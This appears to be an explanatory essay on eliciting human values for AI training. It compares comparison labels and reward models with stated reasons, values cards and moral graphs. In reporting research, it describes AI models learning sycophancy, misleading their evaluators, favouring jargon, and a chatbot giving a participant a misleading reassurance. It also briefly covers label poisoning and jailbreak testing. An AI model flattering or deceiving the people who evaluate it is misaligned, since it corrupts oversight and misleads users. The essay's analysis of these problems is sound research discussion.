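# Eliciting Values Through Stated Reasons Rather Than Pairwise Choices

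## What is the difference between asking which answer is better and asking why?

Value elicitation in artificial intelligence means collecting human judgements about how an AI system should behave, in a form developers can use for training. The systems are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots. A developer first trains such a model to predict how a text continues. A model that predicts well may still give unhelpful or unsafe answers, so the developer trains it further on people's judgements of its answers. Usually a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. That choice, recorded without a reason, is called a comparison label.

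One can also ask the person why they judge as they do. A reasons-based signal is any record of their reasons, such as a sentence in a comment box, a list of principles or the transcript of a long interview.

Comparison labels dominate current practice. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes preference-based training as the most popular approach for language models and notes that paid workers usually provide the labels. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define. They trace this to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that people's choices can be used to infer what they value. Their sample came from papers citing four well-known works on learning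 from human feedback, so it probably leans towards preference methods. But McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers found through a keyword search and also found definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow".

### From labels to a score

Developers rarely use comparison labels directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use the labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model is typically also a language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how engineers replace the part that outputs words with a layer that outputs one number.

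The link between labels and scores comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, now the default for this purpose according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026). Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73 times in 100. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5. Scores of 102 and 101 give 0.73 again, because the prediction depends only on the difference.

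Training reverses this calculation, starting with the labels and looking for scores that make them probable. For each label, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A in the example, the penalty is −ln(0.73), about 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −ln(0.27), about 1.31, and the correction to the scores is larger. Over many thousands of labels, the scores settle where the total penalty is lowest.

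Pairwise comparisons are a practical way to collect data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, points out that a rater may be confident about which of two answers is better without knowing whether one deserves 7.3 or 8.1. The book also cautions that using the formula doesn't require believing that human values are literally a single number, since the score stands for whatever the rater was going by. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the method's assumptions: that preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), that one number captures them, that only the gap in scores matters, and that it makes no difference which rater supplied which label. Real data often violate these assumptions. Even when they all hold, the score measures how strongly people favour an answer but doesn't record their reasons for favouring it.

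### One label, several reasons

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give an example from HelpSteer2, a data set in which annotators compared answers and wrote down their reasons. A user had typed the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer apologised for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asked the user to rephrase in English. The other, longer answer offered help, picked out "flurk" and "glooben" as the unfamiliar terms, and asked for more context. The annotator preferred the longer answer.

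In a written comment, the annotator explained that they found the shorter answer "a little snarky" and its request for English dismissive, and thought the longer one was more open to a prompt that might have been playful. Someone who saw only the label could easily have assumed that the annotator liked the longer answer for identifying exactly which words caused the trouble, and derived the principle "be thorough", when the annotator's concern was closer to "do not brush people off". The two principles favor different answers when a model can give either a short, friendly reply or a long, cold one.

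In a second case from the same data set, a user asked the model to act as an explainer and go into depth on a topic, but didn't name the topic. The annotator again preferred the longer of two replies, but this time the comment praised its structured and detailed plan. The two labels look alike because the longer reply won both times, but the reasons differed, so a guess about the reason that is wrong for the first case is right for the second.

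Bell and colleagues conclude that preference labels underdetermine principles, because one label is compatible with several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses the annotators' written comments to choose among these reasons. This assumes that each comment gives the annotator's actual reason, but an annotator can click first and think of an explanation afterwards. Even without that assumption, the example shows that a careful reader of the label would have missed a reason the annotator was ready to give.

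### Preferences built out of reasons

Standard rational choice theory takes a person's preferences as given. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2013) explain those preferences using motivating reasons and a weighing relation. Motivating reasons are the features of the options that can affect the person's preference. The weighing relation ranks combinations of these features. A person prefers option x to option y exactly when the combination of motivating reasons true of x ranks above the combination true of y.

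A person's preferences must have this structure if they meet two conditions, given a mild assumption about which sets of reasons can motivate the person. First, the person is indifferent between two options when the same motivating reasons are true of both. Second, when a new reason begins to motivate the person but is true of neither option, their preference between the two doesn't change. For example, someone who starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux keeps the same preference between two dinners without wine.

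Their health-care example shows the consequences of trying to infer people's reasons from their choices. Only two features matter in it: whether care is available to everyone, which has a weight of 2, and whether it is cheap for the person choosing, which has a weight of 1. Each person adds up the weights of whichever features motivate them. The table applies these weights to three people and three pairs of options.

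| What motivates the person | Available and cheap, or neither | Available but not cheap, or cheap but not available | Available and cheap, or available but not cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability only | the former (2 to 0) | the former (2 to 0) | indifferent (2 to 2) |
| Cheapness only | the former (1 to 0) | the latter (0 to 1) | the former (1 to 0) |
| Both | the former (3 to 0) | the former (2 to 1) | the former (3 to 2) |

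All three people make the same choice when offered "available and cheap, or neither", so a comparison label for that pair would not distinguish the altruist from the bargain hunter. The other two pairs together distinguish all three people. More labels can therefore help, provided someone thinks to include the pairs where different reasons lead to different choices.

People can also give the same reasons and choose differently. Suppose two people both say that availability and cheapness matter to them, but the first gives more weight to availability and the second to cheapness. They will choose differently between care that is available but not cheap and care that is cheap but not available. A list of reasons, however eloquent, does not determine a choice without weights.

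Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, show that even a complete record of what a person would choose in every situation under study can fit more than one reason-based explanation, and that these explanations may predict different choices in new situations. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related objection to their account. Suppose a person prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee always comes in red cups and the tea in blue. The hypothesis that the person cares only about the colour of the cup predicts every choice correctly. Serving coffee in a blue cup would test that hypothesis, but a developer with a finished data set can't add new choices to it, and a model fitted to the existing ones may have learned to predict from colour instead of taste.

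Dietrich and List's answer is to use other evidence, including what people say. They hypothesize that people are more conscious of the features they notice in the options than of whatever in the situation made those features stand out. If so, a shopper can report reliably that she picked a yoghurt because it was low in fat, but much less reliably that the display had reminded her of her diet.

Outside evidence also matters because a theory with freely adjustable reasons could be made to fit anything. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, respond to this objection by requiring the analyst to commit to which features can motivate the person, which situations bring out which features, or how the person weighs them. Even a modest commitment, such as allowing at most three features to motivate a person at once, means that the person can sort the options into no more than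 eight levels, since three yes-or-no features allow only 2 × 2 × 2 combinations. Interviewing people about their reasons is one way to base such a commitment on something other than their choices.

Asking why is useful, however, only to the extent that people report their reasons accurately. The 2013 theory distinguishes the reasons that explain a preference from those that would justify it. If a policy maker backs the invasion of an oil-producing country to secure cheap oil, that motive explains the preference but doesn't justify it on any mainstream theory of just war. People under criticism sometimes pretend that their reason was more respectable than it was. They can also confabulate, which means sincerely giving a reason that did not produce their judgement.

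### What people supply when asked why

The shortest form of stated reason is a justification attached to a label, such as the comment about the snarky answer. A rubric is more systematic. It lists weighted criteria for scoring the answers to one prompt, and the weights show how much each criterion counts, which a bare list of reasons does not. People can also state principles without looking at any answer. A participant in PRISM, a survey of what people want from AI, asked for a system that is friendly and uplifting, shows nothing vile or unethical, and remembers what the user likes. When developers train a model to follow a list of such principles, the list is called a constitution.

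Interviews draw out people's reasons in more depth. Klingefjord and colleagues used a chatbot to ask 500 Americans what matters in a given situation and turn their replies into values cards. Each card describes one value as a list of what a person attends to when choosing. Participants' judgements about which values are wiser link the cards into a network called a moral graph. In a reflective interview, a person is guided through examining and revising their reasons before anyone records a judgement. A full interview transcript is the longest record of someone's reasons, and it keeps the hesitations and qualifications that a card or a principle leaves out.

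These forms elicit different reasons because the occasion affects what comes to mind. Bell and colleagues compared the comments in HelpSteer2 with the principles in PRISM and found that the comments focused on direct and correct answers, while tone, fairness and safety came up far more often in the principles. One likely cause is that people judging the output of an already well-behaved model seldom see the failures they would most object to.

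Not every reason people give is a value. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that a person uses to choose and that are "not merely instrumental". In their example, someone picking a restaurant for an evening with an old friend considers whether it is open, which is only a practical criterion, and whether it allows the intimacy they want from the friendship, which is a value.

The distinction is sharper on a divisive subject. In one test prompt, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. Favouring a left-wing abortion policy over a right-wing one is a preference, a ranking of the options as the person currently understands them. "Follow the word of the religious leader" is a rule, and "Abortion is Murder" is a slogan. Reaching a decision before the end of the week would be a goal, and a goal often serves an unstated value. Participants' values, by contrast,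 look like questions, such as whether one can help the girl find people with more life experience who could give her perspective. A model can check its reply against that question, which people on both sides of the abortion debate might accept.

Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the line between intrinsic and instrumental is "a bit vague". In their process, a language model has to draw that line during the interview.

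### What "harder to distort" could mean

Much of the interest in stated reasons comes from the hope that they are harder to corrupt than labels. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a rich outsider could bribe the people who label comparisons, or sway them by changing the political climate. They add that anyone can inspect the labels, but it is hard to see which values each one reflects. They expect values cards to be harder to fake, because someone who has never lived by a value will not know what people who live by it pay attention to. However, their claim covers only well-meaning participants influenced by persuasion or faction, and they leave hackers and malicious actors for later work.

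Distortion, in the broad sense, is any systematic gap between the recorded signal and what the person values on reflection, intended or not. Manipulation is distortion that someone causes on purpose. A signal can be resistant to one but vulnerable to the other, so comparing stated reasons with labels requires measuring both distortion and manipulation for each, which makes four measurements.

- How often does the signal err when nobody is attacking it? An evaluator can put the same question to the same person twice, or compare the record with what the person endorses after reflection, and count the discrepancies.
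- What does it cost to move the result on purpose? The unit may be money, working hours or false accounts. An attacker can bribe labellers, coach participants or pose as many participants at once, which is known as a Sybil attack.
- How easily does anyone notice tampering? A tester can plant false entries and count how many the auditors find, and also how many honest entries they wrongly flag.
- How far does one corrupted input move the result? If 73 of 100 raters prefer answer A and a briber turns one of them, the best estimate for that pair slips from 0.73 to 0.72. A planted sentence that reaches a constitution can bear on every answer to which the model applies it, while one that is dropped along the way changes nothing.

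## What distorts comparison labels?

Comparison labels can be distorted even when every rater is honest, because raters respond to an answer's style as well as its content, and developers pool labels from people who want different things. Raters with a stake in the outcome may also misreport their preferences. Once training begins, the model can learn to produce answers that win approval whether or not they deserve it.

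### Length, layout and tone

To measure how much a surface feature sways a judgement, an experimenter has to change only that feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both answers in the pair were model rewrites. In one example, the claim that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure became, in jargon, the claim that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

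For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority view counted as the human preference. Four reward models, all trained on a public collection of labels that includes HelpSteer2, scored the same pairs.

On average, human judges were slightly less likely to choose the answer with the exaggerated feature (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and the choice), while a strong reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36). The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of the cases involving vagueness and jargon.

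The training labels were less skewed. In a sample of 2,500, when only one of the two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. These percentages don't show why annotators chose as they did, since an answer with more jargon may also have been more accurate. In the rewritten pairs, the preference for lists grew stronger when little but the layout differed, and the apparent preference for jargon weakened when little but the jargon differed. Annotators therefore seem to favour lists themselves, while jargon probably accompanied some other quality they were rewarding. The distortion from jargon would then have entered after the annotator's choice, when the reward model had to infer the reason for it.

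The order of the options also affects which one people choose. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Survey respondents also favour the first or last option, depending on the task, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends randomising the order and checking whether the order changes the result. Position also affects AI labellers, which developers often use in place of people. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), their agreement with human choices rose from 63.03% to 69.30% when the answer people had chosen moved from first place to second.

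The evidence on confident tone is less direct. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), adding hedges to an AI partner's wrong statements cut people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34%, so some of the original acceptance depended on the unhedged wording. But the experimenters added those hedges knowing which statements were wrong. When the hedges followed the system's own uncertainty instead, acceptance did not change significantly. The experiment also measured whether people accepted a statement, which differs from choosing between two answers.

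### Flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, people read about a conflict in which an online community had judged one party wrong. They then read an AI response that either affirmed that party's actions or sided with the community, and answered questions from that party's point of view. In the second, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either affirming or non-affirming.

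Participants rated the affirming responses about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. The same responses left them more convinced they were right, by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 10%. A developer who collected only the quality ratings would conclude that affirmation improved the responses. Whether this is distortion in the full sense depends on what participants would say after reflection, which the experiments didn't measure. Each participant rated only one kind of response, so none compared the two directly.

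Flattery had much less effect in Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, where human judges chose the sycophantic version only about half the time. One possible reason is that their sycophantic answers were effusive ("You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"), while Cheng's chatbot simply took the user's side. Another is that the judges were judging answers to someone else's question. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that labels favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person shares any misconception the prompt contains. They have not tested this, but if true, it would matter for products that collect labels from their own users.

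### Raters who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. For a standard reward model, this includes the rater's identity and their condition while labelling. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit for the rater's condition.

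Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, a standard reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

Suppose 60% of raters rank answer A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Each cell below gives the share of raters who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

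| | over A | over B | over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B wins with 1.4 against 1.2 for A, although 60% of the raters prefer A to everything else.

The reason lies in how training fits the scores. If the scores predict fewer wins for an answer than it actually had, raising its score reduces the total penalty. If they predict too many, lowering it does. Training therefore settles where, for every answer a,

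sum over b of sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of P(a preferred to b).

The right-hand side is the total in the table. The left-hand side increases with r(a), so the answer with the higher total must get the higher score. In this example B scores about 0.3 higher than A, and the model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A when 60% actually prefer A to B. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a model that can give each answer any score, which are conditions that real training only approximates.

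Ranking B first has some justification, because no rater puts it last, while 40% put A last. A committee might well choose B as a compromise, but its members would know they were compromising. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability, and that critics have long said it favours bland options over distinctive ones.

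The result also depends on which answers the raters saw. B and C are next to each other in both rankings, as they would be if C were a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the learned scores can depend on how many versions of each answer were sampled, as Halpern and colleagues warn.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two contests and comes first, but the training data omits the votes of the 40%.

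Neither rule takes account of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain ten, the average user gains 1.2 units, yet 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. A student who explained that they could not afford college without the grant would show how much the information matters to them, which the label does not.

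Hidden context can also come from the instructions. In one well-known data set, some raters were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on these labels against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

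Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range indicates that the labels conflict, and a cautious developer can judge the answer by the bottom of its range. In the better of two versions, judging answers this way cut the figure for the combined data to 13.4%, while accuracy at predicting which answer raters found more helpful fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

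### Raters who misreport

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the example above, A's supporters can help A by claiming to prefer C to B. If a little more than a third of them do so, B's total falls below 1.2 and A wins.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem mathematically. They assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and that the developer estimates each rater's weights from that rater's labels. One of their examples has two raters and two features, say detail and warmth. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. One possible answer has half a unit of each feature, and the other has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth.

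If both raters label truthfully, the balanced answer wins with a total value of 1, against 0.75 for the detailed answer. If the first rater instead labels as though they disliked warmth as much as they like detail, the balanced answer appears to be worth nothing to them. Its total drops to 0.5, so the detailed answer wins. The first rater's actual benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater gets nothing.

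In the worst case, a single rater can make an existing method learn almost the worst possible behaviour. In the proof, that rater overstates how much a feature matters to them, and everyone else is indifferent to it, so no other labels offset theirs.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can end up with only 1/k of the achievable benefit, or 1% with 100 raters. Their proof relies on a theorem from voting theory that every strategyproof rule either always obeys the same rater or always chooses between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can turn out very badly for the group. This is a worst-case result, and the loss may be far smaller when raters mostly agree.

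To do better, they propose using the median of the raters' weights. If three raters give warmth weights of 2, 3 and 10, the median is 3, and it stays at 3 if the third rater claims 1,000, while the average would jump from 5 to 335. Since the developer can only estimate the weights, the method picks the behaviour with the best worst-case result across all plausible sets of values.

A rater can still gain by lying under this method, but the maximum gain shrinks as each rater provides more labels, and halving it takes about four times as many. Part of the guaranteed limit on the loss also grows with the number of raters, so a larger panel needs more labels from each member. Each rater must compare answers varied enough to cover any behaviour that a lie might cause, including bad behaviour. The guarantee also requires that the developer can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful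 for real text because adding detail usually adds length. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, so how the method would perform on a language model is unknown.

### Corrupted labels

Someone can also alter labels after raters give them, which is one form of data poisoning. To see how much corruption a reward model tolerates, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in a public data set and trained two models of different sizes on the result. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for chosen and rejected answers, and reversing 32.6% halved it for the larger model.

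Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer that raters chose. But accuracy barely reflected the damage from reversed labels. It fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed, and the smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% when 30% were. Earlier studies had described reward models as robust to random reversals below 30% to 40%, a conclusion one could reach from these accuracy figures. Statistical tests detected corruption when 10% or more of labels were reversed, but they need either several trained models or a set of labels known to be clean, and developers seldom have these.

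Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels and concentrated the errors on close calls, the gap in scores almost disappeared. When the same number of errors fell on clear-cut pairs, most of the gap remained. Honest raters are also most likely to make mistakes on close calls, so the result applies to ordinary carelessness as much as to sabotage.

These percentages come from two small models and one data set. They also measure general damage to the scores, and an attacker with a narrower aim might need a different share. Bad data can also arise by accident and go unnoticed. A scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used data set, distorted its ratings so badly that correcting them changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples. People found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the release.

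### A model that learns to please

Training can turn a small bias in the scores into a large change in behaviour. Developers limit how far the language model drifts from its starting point. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, each answer ends up with the probability

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the training pressure and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a user states something false, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting, the model agrees 54% of the time after training at β = 1, and 76% at β = 2. A model that agreed only once in a thousand times at the start would still do so in fewer than 1% of cases. Weak knowledge and a biased reward together make the problem serious.

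Shapira and colleagues show that whether the labels produce such a bias depends on the average across pairs of the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one. A few pairs in which nearly everyone rejects the agreeing answer can therefore outweigh many in which a small majority prefers it. Suppose 60% of raters choose agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth. The nine pairs contribute about 0.41 each and the tenth about −4.6, so the average is slightly below zero and the reward model favours correction.

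To see how common the bias is in practice, the researchers took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong suggestion or an unjustified challenge. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score for 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where agreement scored higher, and rarer where correction did.

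Subtracting a penalty for agreeing with false statements would stop the amplification, and Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that does so. But the developer then needs a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

Wu shows that a reward model's scores can rise even when the answers it picks are not getting better. For each of 200 prompts, a reward model trained on corrupted labels picked the best of up to 64 answers, and an uncorrupted one graded the pick. With half the labels reversed, which leaves no information in them, the picks were no better than random. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Its scores tracked answer length more closely than the uncorrupted model's did, so they were not random. The grader was another reward model,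 so the test doesn't show how people would have judged the answers. Wu also cites earlier work in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people evaluating them.

### What protects comparisons

Comparisons are easy for raters. Halpern and colleagues note that people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at articulating it, so a rater who can't say what is wrong with a condescending answer can still choose the other one. Comparisons are also cheap. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid a dollar per judgement for a task that took three to four minutes and included a written justification, and a choice alone takes less time.

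Because comparison labels are cheap, a developer can show the same pair in both orders to check for position bias, or give it to several raters to see how often they agree. A simple program can also find every set of choices that violates transitivity.

Developers can also add comparisons to correct a known bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models on extra pairs in which an answer with an exaggerated feature always lost. The models' average rate of conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with larger drops for jargon and vagueness. For sycophancy the rate rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already favoured it less than people did and the extra pairs widened that gap.

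Repeating comparisons can also reveal how unstable they are. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in a standard data set only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Asking raters to confirm their choices is a weak safeguard, since the same participants missed 91% of the cases in which Wu secretly swapped their chosen answer for the other one. Repetition also can't expose a bias that the raters share. Participants in both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the affirming answers higher, and more ratings from similar people would only have made that result look more secure.

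## How does an interview become a values card and a moral graph?

Moral Graph Elicitation, an interview process that Klingefjord and colleagues tested with 500 Americans, begins by asking people for their reasons, which repeated comparisons cannot reveal. Once the values cards are written, people compare values instead of answers. They read short stories in which someone moves from one card's value to another's, and say whether that person became wiser. An algorithm uses their judgments to pick the wisest cards for each kind of situation.

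OpenAI funded the trial. The authors ran it through their research group, the Meaning Alignment Institute.

### What a person pays attention to

The idea that a value is a non-instrumental criterion for choosing comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thought of values as a language for evaluating options, which can look noble or mundane. The idea of a more comprehensive value, which shows how to balance two others, comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. For instance, someone who cares about both honesty and tact may arrive at a value that determines when each should come first.

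These ideas are still too loose to put on a card, since people who say they value honesty may mean different things by it. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore draw on research that treats a choice as a series of small decisions to keep or reject an option. What a person notices along the way depends on their criteria for choosing, so the chatbot asks what they pay attention to and records each answer as an attentional policy. It should then drop the policies that only help the person make the choice. The remaining policies are "constitutive", meaning that the person sees following them as part of living well. The paper's final definition of a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

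Under this definition, honesty splits into several values. The paper gives three cards, paraphrased here.

| Card | What the person attends to |
|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Doubts that arise from the limits of their methods; the difference between fact and speculation; evidence that should change their view |
| Honest Exchange | Phrasings the other person will not misread; details that do justice to the topic; openings for the other person to share what they know |
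| Embodied Authenticity | Bodily sensations that show whether they endorse their own words; chances to speak from the heart when it feels risky |

Suppose a friend asks three people whether a medical treatment works. The first explains how weak the evidence is. The second checks how the friend understood the answer. The third may stop mid-sentence because the reassurance they are offering feels false. All three are being honest, but a model would behave differently depending on which of them it imitated.

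A language model writes each card's title and summary, which Klingefjord and colleagues consider much less important than the list beneath them. The list makes it easier to tell whether two people share a value, and it gives anyone grading a model's reply specific things to look for. But the list has no weights, so the card for Embodied Authenticity doesn't specify how much risk a person should accept to speak from the heart.

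### From a slogan to a card

Participants in the trial picked one of three prompts. In the first, a Christian girl asks about an abortion. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old son do his homework instead of sitting at the computer. The third is a question about what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, conducted the interviews.

People usually describe their values as goals, rules or slogans rather than as things they attend to, so the chatbot's instructions include four ways to get past such answers.

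- It can ask about similar choices, and what the person pays attention to when making them. This is the usual opening.
- If the person states a rule or a slogan, it can ask what good thing the rule is there to protect.
- If the person can't answer, it can ask for a story from their own life in which they lived by the value.
- If no story comes to mind, it can ask about someone they admire for living by the value, and what that person would notice.

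The paper prints one interview in full. The participant, a Christian, began by writing that the girl should not have the abortion and that life is sacred to God, adding, "You would be committing murder." A language model later rated the opening messages and scored this one as the most ideological response to the abortion question.

When the chatbot asked for a personal experience, she replied with a commandment. It then asked about a difficult decision that her faith had guided. She recalled that in college she had thought she was pregnant, and that she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. Looking back, she noticed how scared she had been and how little she had thought about the outcome. She had since changed her mind about abortion. She tried to think of how others would feel, and looked to the Bible for guidance.

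The chatbot turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. Its four policies cover decisions guided by those beliefs, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not following them. The participant had never mentioned loyalty or blessing, and the card omits her concern for how other people would feel.

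She approved the card only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot answered that the card was specific to her and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", but she still said no. The chatbot then asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, but the printed card doesn't include that restriction.

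Participants can normally keep editing a card until it satisfies them, and we can't tell from one transcript how often they fail to get there. But the chatbot's reassurance was misleading, because the graph is meant to guide a model that everyone uses. The interview turned a slogan into something that people of other religions could share, but this participant objected to that feature of the card.

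### Merging cards

Participants can't vote on each other's values if every card is unique, so the system merges duplicates. It keeps a pool of accepted cards. When an interview yields a new one, software searches the pool for cards whose attentional policies are similar in meaning, ignoring titles and summaries. A language model then checks four conditions:

- Someone following either list would attend to exactly the same things.
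- The person who produced one card would feel that the other captures fully what they care about.
- The two cards are about equally detailed.
- Both people would accept any remaining difference as an oversight and want both cards corrected.

If all four conditions hold, the participant sees the existing card instead of the new one and rates how well it fits. A person can therefore end up endorsing a card that came from another participant's interview. When Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants about these merged cards after the process, 95% felt well represented. This suggests that the merging rarely went badly wrong, but it is weaker evidence that the first condition held, because someone can feel well represented by a card that omits something they attend to.

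### Stories that decide the arrows

An arrow from one card to another means that participants judged the second value wiser in a stated context, such as "When advising someone in distress". Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another, for a given person and context, if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other. The wiser value may clarify what was really important about the old one, or balance the old one with another concern.

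Participants judge a transition story, because few people could apply that definition to two bare lists. GPT-4 first groups cards that might be more and less wise versions of the same thing. For a pair of cards, it writes down what both values were really about, what the person came to understand about the first value, and what becomes of each policy on the first card. Finally, it turns these notes into a first-person story.

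In the paper's example, the old card is "Inspiring Discipline", the new one is "Igniting Curiosity", and the context is a lack of motivation. In GPT-4's proposed explanation, both values were about achievement and personal growth, but curiosity can drive these more powerfully than discipline alone. The new value replaces strategies for instilling discipline with guiding people towards their passions. In the finished story, the narrator used to stick to routines and ended up exhausted, but then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy, unforced research. Participants read the story beside the two cards and answer yes, no or not sure.

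Some pairs of good values get no arrow. For example, participants saw neither igniting a child's curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment as the better value. Someone who moved from one to the other would have decided that something else mattered, which the paper calls a shift in focus.

The stories make the task manageable, but GPT-4 writes each one to make the change sound like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people.

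Each participant judged three stories, chosen for being close in theme to the participant's own card. In the paper, an arrow requires a majority to agree that the second value is wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), an earlier report on the same trial, describes stricter rules. The institute discarded an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. For example, if 55% called a change wiser and 40% called it less wise, the arrow would pass the majority test but probably fail the stricter one. Of 71 candidate arrows with enough votes, the institute removed only 2 because of disagreement about direction.

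### From arrows to a ranking

Klingefjord and colleagues choose among the cards with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages, which gives a page a higher score when other high-scoring pages link to it. They reject the simpler method of counting how many people support each card for two reasons. People revise their values as they learn, and averaging those values would mean settling for "the fat middle of wisdom". Values also depend on context, so a value that suits life in a small town may not suit a city, and a count would lose that information.

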